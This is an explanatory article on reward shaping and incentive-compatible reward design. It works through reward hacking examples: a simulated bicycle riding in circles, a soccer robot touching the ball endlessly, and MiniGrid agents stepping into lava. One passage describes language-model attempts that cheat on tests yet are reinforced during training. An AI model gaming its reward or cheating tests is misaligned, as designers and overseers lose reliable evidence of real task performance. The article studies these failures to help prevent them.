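# Reward shaping and incentive-compatible reward design: can rewards be set so that agents gain nothing from repeating proxy behaviour?

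## Rewards, proxies and what it means to gain nothing

Reinforcement learning is a method of training software by trial and reward. A program, called an agent, acts; a scoring rule returns a number; and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the scoring rule so that the agent learns faster. Incentive-compatible reward design applies a standard from economics, under which the agent does best for itself by doing what the designer wants. Both are difficult because training reinforces whatever the rule rewards. If the rule rewards something that merely stands in for the task, the agent will tend to repeat the stand-in.

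### States, actions and returns

In the standard model, the Markov decision process, a state is the situation the agent is in, an action is a choice available there, and a policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, possibly at random. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or one run of the task, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, so rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ give a return of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

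*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example that can be checked by hand. An agent in a corridor of three cells, L, M and R, can step left or right. The only reward is 1 for entering R, after which no further reward is possible, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If every step succeeded, the agent would reach R from L in two steps, for a return of 0.9, because the reward is discounted once. In the published version, a step fails one time in five and leaves the agent where it was. The expected return V from M then satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because after a failed step the agent faces the same problem one step later. This gives V ≈ 0.976. The same reasoning gives 0.857 from L, and stepping right is optimal everywhere.

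The same terms apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), the policy as the model itself and the episode as one complete response. The reward is typically zero until the end, when a checker or a learned model scores the answer. Developers nearly always set the discount factor γ to 1, so long and short answers with the same score have the same return. Setting γ to 0.999 would cut the reward for a 1,000-token answer to about 37 per cent of its full value, an implicit length penalty that, according to Yang and colleagues, developers have hardly explored.

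### Proxies and reward hacking

Designers cannot write "a clean house" or "a helpful answer" directly into a reward function, so they reward a measurable quantity, called a proxy, such as the absence of visible dirt or a high score from a model of human preferences. The task reward, which defines the task in training before anyone adds a bonus, is often a proxy too, so it can be wrong even when the bonus added to it has no flaws.

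Reward hacking is earning high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The survey traces this behaviour to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when there is strong pressure to raise it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy and a "true" reward, which stands for what the designer really wants, hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true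 value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot can only clean a room or leave it.

That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5. Cleaning the attic four times in ten and the kitchen every time earns only 0.4 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may randomise, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is linear in how often the agent does each thing, so for any other pair, some change in policy slightly lowers the proxy return while raising the true return by more, or the reverse.

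The theorem proves that a bad trade exists, but not that training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive to be useful. It argues that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal, and should count a case as hacking only if the true reward ends up below some threshold. That seems right for practice, where a slightly imperfect proxy may do no harm. Still, in an experimental study that Skalse and colleagues cite, researchers built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

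### Why designers pay for progress

A reward given only at the end leaves an agent little to exploit but also little to learn from, since an agent that never reaches the goal never receives it. Yang and colleagues note that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. A solver that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot repair a mistake completes a ten-step solution about 35% of the time, and a hundred-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts. Almost all the hundred-step attempts would earn zero, so the training algorithm could not tell from the rewards which attempt came closest.

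Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are given for intermediate progress. In language-model training, they have used these rewards to encourage suitable length, correct format, a particular style, readable grammar and step-by-step progress towards an answer.

This problem arises in the corridor if every step succeeds and we add a bonus of 0.5 for each step from L to M because M is nearer the goal. An agent that walks straight from L to R has a return of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. An agent that paces between L and M forever collects 0.5 on every second step, for a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. Pacing has the higher return for any bonus above roughly 0.21, which is about a fifth of the final reward.

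Any reward that an agent can collect repeatedly gives it an incentive to repeat the proxy behaviour. A reward r that is available now and every k steps afterwards has a total discounted value of r/(1 − γᵏ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the reward for finishing comes only once. For a language model with γ = 1, only the maximum response length limits the total. Yang and colleagues conclude that shaping and reward hacking go together, because each added reward component gives the policy something else to exploit.

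### Three meanings of "gains nothing"

A designer who promises that an agent gains nothing from repeating a behaviour may be promising any of three things:

- Repetition does not raise the return. Another lap adds zero to the total, or lowers it.
- The optimal policy is unchanged. Whatever was best before the designer added a bonus is still best afterwards, a property known as policy invariance.
- No single training update reinforces the behaviour. At no point does the algorithm make the behaviour more likely.

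Individual learning updates can reinforce part of a loop even when repeating the whole loop adds nothing to the return. Suppose we replace the careless bonus in the corridor with a matched reward and penalty, giving 0.45 for the step from L to M and subtracting 0.5 for leaving M in either direction. The straight walk from L returns 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, exactly its value before there was any bonus. A round trip from L to M and back returns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so repetition adds nothing to the return, and stepping right remains optimal. But if an algorithm starts with all its estimates at zero and updates them after every step, it raises its estimate of the step from L to M the first time the agent takes it, because the reward of 0.45 arrives immediately and the offsetting penalty arrives only when the agent leaves M.

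Each state is assigned a number (here 0.5 for M and 0 for the others), and the bonus for moving between states is γ times the next state's number minus the current state's number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that bonuses of this form, called potential-based shaping, preserve the optimal policy. They can still affect learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates of each action's return already include those numbers. The bonuses can therefore send the agent towards the goal sooner or, if the designer chose the numbers badly, towards the wrong place for a while.

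Policy invariance can also hold while the agent still gains from repetition. Suppose a designer mistakenly includes the 0.5 for every step from L to M in the task reward. The optimal policy is then to pace back and forth, and adding a policy-invariant bonus doesn't change that. The guarantee covers only the effect of adding the bonus, so it doesn't correct a flawed task reward. In the best-known case of such a flaw, a racing boat circled to hit targets instead of finishing the race.

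The opposite failure does not require repetition. If a second exit at the left end of the corridor gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, the agent can use it only once, but the best policy is now to walk away from R.

Many algorithms compare each attempt's score with the batch average and reinforce only the attempts that score above it. If every attempt in a batch cheats on a test and scores 1, none is above the average, so the update doesn't reinforce cheating, even though cheating still earns full marks. If the next batch contains an honest attempt that fails, the cheating attempts will again score above the average, and training will reinforce them.

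### Incentive compatibility

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies a version of this problem with people instead of programs. It starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. Rules are incentive compatible when each participant does best by doing, or truthfully reporting, what the rules ask. The strict form, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires this to hold whatever the other participants do.

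The textbook case is the sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Garrido-Merchán works through the cases. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. Bidding 10 wins at a price of 7, for a surplus of 3. Bidding 12 gives the same result, and bidding 5 loses the item and the surplus. If the bidder instead values the item at 5, an honest bid loses and costs nothing, while a bid of 8 wins at 7 and leaves the bidder 2 worse off. A dishonest bid never leaves the bidder better off and sometimes leaves them worse off, because the bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. The counterpart in training would be a reward term that does not depend on the agent's own action, so the action cannot inflate it.

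Garrido-Merchán makes the correspondence between the two fields explicit:

| Reward design | Mechanism design | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Payment rule | What the designer writes |
| Optimal policy under that reward | Equilibrium | What self-interested behaviour then looks like |
| Specification | Social choice function | What the designer wants to happen |
| Reward hacking | Failure of incentive compatibility | The intended behaviour is not the best-paid one |

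On this account, choosing rewards so that the optimal policy is the desired one is exactly a mechanism design problem with one participant. This mostly restates the difficulty. The auction works because the price comes from someone else's bid, and a designer who trains one agent often has no such outside quantity to base rewards on. Mechanism design also assumes that participants find their best response, so it applies to returns and optimal policies but is little help in predicting what a given training update will reinforce.

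The correspondence does help sort additions to a reward by their purpose. Garrido-Merchán treats potential-based shaping as a change that keeps the agent's best response the same, and contrasts it with a road toll, which is meant to change what drivers do. Potential-based shaping suits a designer whose task reward is sound but slow to learn from. If the task reward is flawed, keeping the same best response preserves the flaw, so the designer needs an addition that changes it, as a toll does.

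Both kinds appear in the cases below. The earliest cases involve hand-written rewards in simulated worlds and bonuses for reaching places the agent has not seen. Later ones involve language models, whose rewards come from step-by-step scores, learned models of human preference and software tests. The last are schemes that reward honest reports, or that must work for agents whose aims and abilities the designer does not know.

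## A bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem that followed

Shaping came into machine learning from animal training. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of course notes, credits the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simpler acts. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and then for bringing them back. If the dog starts going in and out of the closet for treats, the trainer can stop rewarding that step. Parr doubts that designers can practicably keep adjusting rewards this way for a robot or a program. If they fix the bonus in advance, the agent can keep collecting it throughout training.

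### The bicycle and the ball

A simulated bicycle at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen became the standard example of how reward shaping can go wrong. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described the balancing half of the work. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only reward was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. The 40 agents fell an average of about 500 times each before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, at which point Randløv stopped the training.

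A penalty for falling gives the agent no reason to ride anywhere in particular. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) therefore set the agent the harder problem of keeping its balance and reaching a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding closer to the goal and did not penalise it for riding further away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". Ng and colleagues later traced failures of this kind to the form of the bonus.

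Some geometry shows why the bicycle gained by circling. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres and the goal outside it, the bicycle comes 40 metres closer to the goal on one part of the lap and moves 40 metres away on the rest. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, each lap earns 40 metres' worth of reward and returns the bicycle to where it started. This is only about a third of what a straight ride to the goal earns per metre, but the straight ride ends at the goal, while the bicycle can keep earning reward by circling.

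In Parr's version of the story, the designers instead reward the agent for balancing, and it circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That could happen too, but Randløv and Alstrøm's own account is more instructive, because rewarding progress towards the goal looks much safer than rewarding balance.

Parr gives a similar example from robot soccer alongside the bicycle. The natural reward is for scoring goals, and the proposed shaping adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates", in Parr's word, touching the ball continually and never trying to score. Suppose a touch earns 1, a goal earns 100 and the robot can touch the ball twice a second. Without discounting, 50 seconds of vibrating earn as much as a goal. Cutting the reward for a touch to 0.1 only increases this to a little over eight minutes, and cutting it much further removes the guidance the reward was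 meant to give.

### The theorem

The bicycle and the robot both exploited the same gap in the rewards. The agent earned something for moving to a better position, moved back without paying anything, and earned the reward again. Potential-based shaping makes the agent pay for moving back. If Φ(s) is the potential, or number, that the designer gives state s, a move from s to a next state s′ earns the shaping reward

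F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, each metre closer to the goal would add 1 to the reward and each metre farther away would subtract 1, so a full lap would add nothing.

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with these rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. The proof does not depend on the task reward or on the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, so a designer can rely on the theorem without knowing how the environment works or what the best policy is.

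To see why it holds, follow an agent along any path of states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and add up the shaping rewards with their discounts:

- The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- The second step comes one step later, so its shaping reward counts γ times as much. It adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- The third step adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) after N steps. On an endless path with γ below 1, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. On a path that ends, it is zero if the end state has potential 0. In both cases, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀).

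That amount, Φ(s₀), depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping subtracts it from the return of every path that starts at s₀, and so from the expected return of every policy, even when the policy and the environment are random. Because every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, the best policy stays the same.

Ng and colleagues reached the result through the Bellman equation, the standard condition that optimal values satisfy. Write Q(s, a) for the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. The equation sets Q(s, a) equal to the expected value of the reward R plus γ times the largest Q available in the next state:

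Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Now define Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and replacing each Q on the right by Q̂ plus the matching potential, gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)].

This is the Bellman equation for the same problem with the shaping reward added. Its solution is unique, so Q̂ must give the optimal values for the shaped problem. In each state, these values differ from the original ones by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

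The same subtraction applies to policies that are not optimal, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best possible return before shaping also falls 0.1 short afterwards. This matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. If the theorem covered only optimal policies, a slightly suboptimal agent could do well on the shaped reward and badly on the task.

According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975 under the name of the transformation method. In their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues added a partial converse and connected the result to the bugs that designers kept running into.

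### A loop worked through in numbers

A three-state example shows the effect of the cancellation. An agent starts in A and can move to B. From B it can go back to A or enter the goal G, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for G. Under the task reward alone, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and looping between A and B has a return of 0.

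Suppose the designer adds a plain bonus of 1 for each move from A to B. The straight route now returns 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. An agent that loops forever collects 1 on every second step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26, so looping is now optimal.

With potential-based shaping, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and moving back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. Entering the goal earns 4 − 2 = 2. The straight route earns 0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 in total. One lap earns 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19, and endless laps earn −0.19/0.19 = −1.

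| Rewards | A to B | B to A | B to G | Return for going straight to the goal | Return for looping forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Plain bonus of 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.8 | −1.1 | 2 | 2.6 | −1 |
| Potentials subtracted without the discount | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.53 |

The loop and the straight route both lose 1, because both start in A, which has a potential of 1. The loop's total falls to −1 and the straight route's falls from 3.6 to 2.6, so the −1 is not a punishment for looping. The straight route stays 3.6 ahead of the loop, as it was before the designer added the shaping reward.

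As in the corridor, single steps of the loop still earn a positive reward, here 0.8 for every move from A to B. Good steps can also earn a negative shaping reward, such as the −2 for entering the goal. The guarantee applies to whole returns, so judging the shaping rewards one step at a time may give the wrong idea of what they encourage.

The shaping return for a loop can even be positive. A lap of k steps that begins and ends in a state with potential Φ adds (γᵏ − 1)Φ, which has the opposite sign to Φ, and potentials based on distance are usually negative. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 0.9, an agent that stands still 10 metres away receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 if it stays there forever. It gains no advantage by doing so, because an agent that walks to the goal from the same spot also receives 10 from the shaping,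 in addition to any reward from the task itself. Wiewiora writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from potential-based shaping, but with negative potentials and discounting, that holds only in comparison with the agent's alternatives.

Parr notes that designers sometimes leave the discount out of the formula, and the last row of the table shows the effect. Each lap now gains 1 and loses 0.9, so looping has a positive return that the straight route does not share, and the goal's lead shrinks from 3.6 to 2.27. This does no harm when the goal is worth 4. If the goal were worth only 1, the straight route would return 0.1 and the loop 0.53, so the agent would do best by never finishing. With the discount included, the goal would stay ahead by 0.9, the same lead it has under the task reward alone.

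### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

In the 1999 paper's converse result, Ng and colleagues claim that any transformation of the reward other than potential-based shaping may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. They exclude multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, which is harmless. If an added bonus is not potential-based, they claim only that it changes the optimal policy in *some* environment. It may leave the optimal policy unchanged in many others, so the converse is narrower than the common summary that only potential-based shaping is safe.

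Such an environment does not have to contain a loop. Suppose the agent still gets the plain bonus of 1 for moving from A to B, but can now also step straight from A to G and cannot return from B to A. Without the bonus, the direct step is worth 4 and the route through B is worth 3.5 after discounting, so the direct step is better. The bonus raises the value of the route through B to 4.5, which makes the detour the better choice.

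The same construction works for any bonus whose discounted total differs between two routes with the same endpoints. If the task reward makes the route with the smaller bonus better by half the difference between the two totals, adding the bonus makes the other route better. To be safe in every environment, a bonus must therefore add up to the same discounted total on every route from a given state to the end.

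The formula follows from that requirement. Let Φ(s) be minus the bonus for stepping from s directly to the end state. An agent that goes through s′ first earns F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′), since the bonus for the second step is −Φ(s′) and is discounted by γ because it comes one step later. This total must equal the bonus for the direct step, −Φ(s), so F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A bonus that agents cannot exploit in any environment of this kind must therefore be potential-based.

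The argument depends on being able to choose any environment, including one with direct steps to the end that a real task may not allow. *Reward Shaping* says that Ng and colleagues assumed what it calls complete transition dynamics, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse from weaker assumptions in 2022.

Designers usually have one environment in mind, and other bonuses can be safe there. In the original three-state example, any plain bonus below about 0.84 for the move from A to B leaves the goal as the best choice. But that limit depends on the task. A bonus of 0.7 is safe when the goal reward is 4 but makes looping optimal when it is 3. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, with the goal reward still at 4, lowers the limit to about 0.08, because the agent then gives much more weight to later laps.

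A designer could instead subtract 1 from the reward for every move from B back to A and add no bonus. This penalty isn't potential-based, but it can't change the optimal policy here, because no optimal policy makes that move. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

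The difficulty is knowing which of these changes are safe. To penalize going back safely, the designer has to know that going back is never right. If the agent sometimes needed to fetch something from A, the penalty could keep it from doing so. To find the safe limit for a plain bonus, the designer has to know the size of the final reward and the length of the shortest loop. A designer who knew all this might have little need for shaping. Potential-based shaping requires only a guess at how promising each state is, and a bad guess doesn't change the optimal policy.

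### What a bad guess can still do

A bad guess can slow learning, and Wiewiora (2003) showed exactly how the guess affects the learner's estimates. His result concerns learners that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from each action in each state. After every step, the learner moves one Q-value a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the reward it has just received plus γ times the highest Q-value for the next state.

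The equivalence is between a shaped learner and an unshaped one that starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. The two make the same updates if they go through the same experiences in the same order with the same learning rate.

The three-state example can show this with α set to 0.5. The shaped learner's estimates all start at 0, while the unshaped learner's start at 1 for each action in A and 2 for each action in B. Both learners move from A to B. The shaped learner receives 0.8 and its estimates for B are 0, so its error is 0.8 and it raises its estimate for that move by half of this, or 0.4. The unshaped learner receives no reward, but its estimates for B are 2, so its error is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 and it also raises its estimate by 0.4.

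Both learners then move back to A. The shaped learner receives a shaping reward of −1.1 and its best estimate in A is 0.4, so its error is −1.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.74. The unshaped learner's best estimate in A is 1.4 and its estimate for going back was 2, so its error is 0.9 × 1.4 − 2 = −0.74. Both lower their estimate for going back by 0.37. The proof by induction repeats this step. If the two tables have changed by equal amounts so far, the shaping reward in one calculation matches the added potentials in the other, so the next changes are also equal.

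Equal changes lead to equal behaviour only if the learner chooses actions by the *differences* between its estimates. After the two moves above, the shaped learner values going back from B at −0.37 and entering the goal at 0, while the unshaped learner values them at 1.63 and 2. The gap is 0.37 for both, so a learner that picks the highest estimate makes the same choice with or without shaping. The same holds for a learner that picks the highest most of the time and otherwise acts at random, and for one that uses the common softmax rule, under which the odds between two actions depend on the gap between their estimates. A learner that chose actions in proportion to the raw estimates would behave differently with shaping, but Wiewiora observes that almost all the policies in use depend only on differences.

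He proved the result for Q-learning, the algorithm described here, and states that it extends to Sarsa and other methods that learn from successive estimates, including versions that spread credit back over earlier steps. For tasks with a table of separate states, he concludes that designers should set the starting estimates and skip the shaping rewards. Shaping may still be useful when states are continuous, such as the lean of a bicycle, because a designer can write down a potential that would be hard to express as starting estimates in the learner's representation of states.

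The equivalence also clarifies in what sense the agent gains from the early steps of a loop. A shaped agent that heads for B because the move gives a shaping reward of 0.8 behaves like an unshaped agent that starts with an estimate that B is worth 2. Under the usual conditions for these algorithms to converge, further experience corrects that estimate, and the agent stops acting on the original one. Experience does not correct an agent's pursuit of a plain bonus in this way, because the bonus does raise the return.

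The correction can take a long time. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the starting estimates are below the true values, the time before the agent first finds the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates start too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because each action turns out worse than expected and the agent moves on to untried ones. By the equivalence, the choice of potential has the same effect, so potentials that are too low can keep an agent from finding the goal for a very long time, even though they leave the optimal policy unchanged.

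Both the theorem and the equivalence assume a potential that stays fixed. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that the guidance in current systems often changes while the agent learns, as with bonuses for novelty. He also asks when such guarantees still hold alongside other standard parts of deep learning systems, such as automatic rescaling of rewards and stores of past experience that the agent learns from again, neither of which was part of Wiewiora's table-based setup.

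### Faster learning on a grid

The best potential for each state is its optimal value. In the three-state example, these values are 3.6 for A and 4 for B. With these potentials, moving from A to B or from B to G earns 0 in total, while going back earns −0.76. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because the right move has a higher immediate reward than the wrong one. Nobody knows these values before solving the task, so Ng and colleagues recommended approximating them, and tested this approach on two small problems.

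The first problem was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent chose one of four directions at each step and moved that way with probability 0.8; otherwise it moved in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting. Since the random moves roughly cancel out, an attempt to approach the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress. Ng and colleagues therefore estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, divided by 0.8, and used this estimate as the potential. On a ten-by-ten grid, the start is 18 steps from the goal, so its potential is −22.5. They ran the learner with this potential, with half of it, and with no shaping.

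Even a rough potential helps the agent learn which way to go. With the full potential, a step closer to the goal earns 1.25 minus the step penalty of 1, for a net reward of 0.25. A step away has a net reward of −2.25. Some moves are random, so an agent in the middle of the grid can expect a reward of 0 when it tries to approach the goal and −2 when it tries to move away. With half the potential, the expected rewards are −0.5 and −1.5. These figures are wrong as estimates of value, but they still rank the two actions correctly from the first step. Without shaping, every step has a reward of −1, so the agent learns nothing about direction until it reaches the goal by chance.

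In the second problem, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is an estimate of the number of steps the task takes and n is how many of the five subgoals (the four flags and the goal) the agent has completed. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is on average halfway to the next subgoal. With t at 40, the potential rises from −36 at the start to −28 after the first flag, so collecting that flag earns 8. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate. They report in their abstract that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can lead to "substantial reductions in learning time".

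These tests are modest because the task reward in both already discouraged wandering by penalising every step, and the designers knew the layout well enough to estimate values by hand. The experiments therefore support the claim about speed, but only the proof supports the claim about loops.

The flag problem shows that, for the proof to apply, the state must record the progress a designer wants to reward. Ng and colleagues added to the state a record of which flags the agent had already collected. The potential could then rise by 8 for the first flag only once, and returning to the same square earned nothing more. If the state had held only the agent's position, any potential would have had the same value on the first visit as on the tenth. A designer who still wanted to reward the flag would have had to reward every arrival, as with the robot and its ball.

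## Agents that walked into lava although the theorem held

The theorem of Ng and colleagues compares policies by their returns over whole episodes, but a learning algorithm learns from single steps and short stretches of experience, and its estimates of later rewards are poor early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect of this in two small navigation tasks. Although they applied potential-based shaping correctly, one reasonable-looking potential more than doubled the rate at which agents died early in training.

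### Two grids and four rewards

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for testing agents. The agent starts in one corner of a nine-by-nine grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A line with a single opening separates the two corners. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal earns 1 minus a deduction for time, or about 0.94 for a 20-step success. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only nearby cells, in a 7×7 or 5×5 window.

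Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared four main rewards. The first was the task reward alone. The second added shaping with a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by that distance at the start. The third replaced the straight-line distance with the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. Both potentials are −1 at the start and rise towards 0 at the goal. The fourth was a control that used the straight-line distance but, like the bicycle's reward, rewarded progress without penalising moves away from the goal.

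All the agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps, with γ at 0.99. These are the results for LavaCrossing, where "early" means the first 500,000 steps:

| Reward | View | Average success during training | Success at the end | Runs that never learned | Early episodes that ended in lava |
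|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 7×7 | 0.56 | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 7×7 | 0.45 | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 7×7 | 0.84 | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Progress-only bonus | 7×7 | 0.00 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
| Task reward only | 5×5 | 0.44 | 71% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 5×5 | 0.45 | 71% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 5×5 | 0.79 | 89% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

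The shortest-path potential helped because it rises along the route through the opening, which the unshaped agents had trouble finding. In five unshaped runs with the wider view, lava ended 61% of episodes in the first 50,000 steps. After about 100,000 steps, most failures were timeouts, and in 88% of those timeouts the agent had not crossed the line of lava. The straight-line potential rises towards the lava wherever the opening is off to one side, and it made no detectable difference to learning speed.

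The advantage of the shortest-path potential over no shaping is borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer with the narrower one (p = 0.007). This potential also requires a full map, which a designer may not have. On SimpleCrossing, the unshaped agents already averaged 0.89 or better, so shaping could not raise the average much, and with the narrower view the straight-line potential lowered it from 0.94 to 0.82.

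None of the 20 runs with the progress-only bonus learned either task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 per round. Repeating this forever has a discounted value of about 2, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. Looping earns the bonus only while the episode lasts, and these agents rarely died.

### Why a fatal step earned more than a good one

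The agents died early because the shaping potential Φ is negative everywhere short of the goal but zero wherever an episode ends, including in lava. A step from state s into any ending therefore earns a shaping reward of γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s), which is positive.

Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava from there earns 0.5 at once, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12. An algorithm that compared the two moves by immediate reward would choose the lava.

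The advantage disappears over the whole episode, because the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is 1, whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. An agent that dies receives at once the shaping reward it would otherwise have collected in small amounts by walking on. The two outcomes differ only in the task reward, which is zero for dying and close to 1 for a quick success, so dying is never optimal.

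PPO can in principle correct for the early shaping reward. Alongside the policy, it trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the remaining return. If the critic had learned the shaped returns perfectly, its prediction would already include the 0.5, and the fatal step would look no better than it does without shaping. But at the start of training the critic hasn't learned these returns, and it has to learn them from a small window of cells, although the potential depends on where the agent is on the whole map.

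Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted from this argument that shaping would increase deaths early on, and it did with both potentials and both views. They treat the death rates as exploratory, but the straight-line rates are far above the unshaped ones. Their argument does not fully explain the difference between the two potentials, since both reward the fatal step. The straight-line potential also rewards walking up to the lava, which may explain the rest of the difference.

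Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to make the cells next to the lava less attractive by lowering their potential by a further 0.118. Average success hardly changed (0.47 against 0.45), and the early death rate was 56.3% instead of 53.3%. The change was unpromising because the fatal step earns minus the potential of the cell the agent leaves. Lowering that potential therefore raises the reward for dying by the same amount, from 0.5 to about 0.62 halfway along. It may also discourage the agent from using the opening, which lies in the same line as the lava.

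### Why every ending needs a potential of zero

A more direct repair would be to give lava a potential of −1, so that the fatal step halfway along would earn −0.49. This wouldn't change the optimal policy in LavaCrossing, because dying is never the right choice there. But it would give up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that nonzero potentials at terminal states can make a different policy optimal.

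In his example, the agent makes a single choice between two endings, one with a task reward of 100 and the other with none. The designer has assigned a potential of 10 to the good ending, 1,000 to the worthless one and 0 to the state where the agent chooses. Choosing the good ending therefore earns 100 + 10γ, and choosing the worthless one earns 1,000γ. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 109 and 900. The worthless ending earns more whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers almost every value anyone would use.

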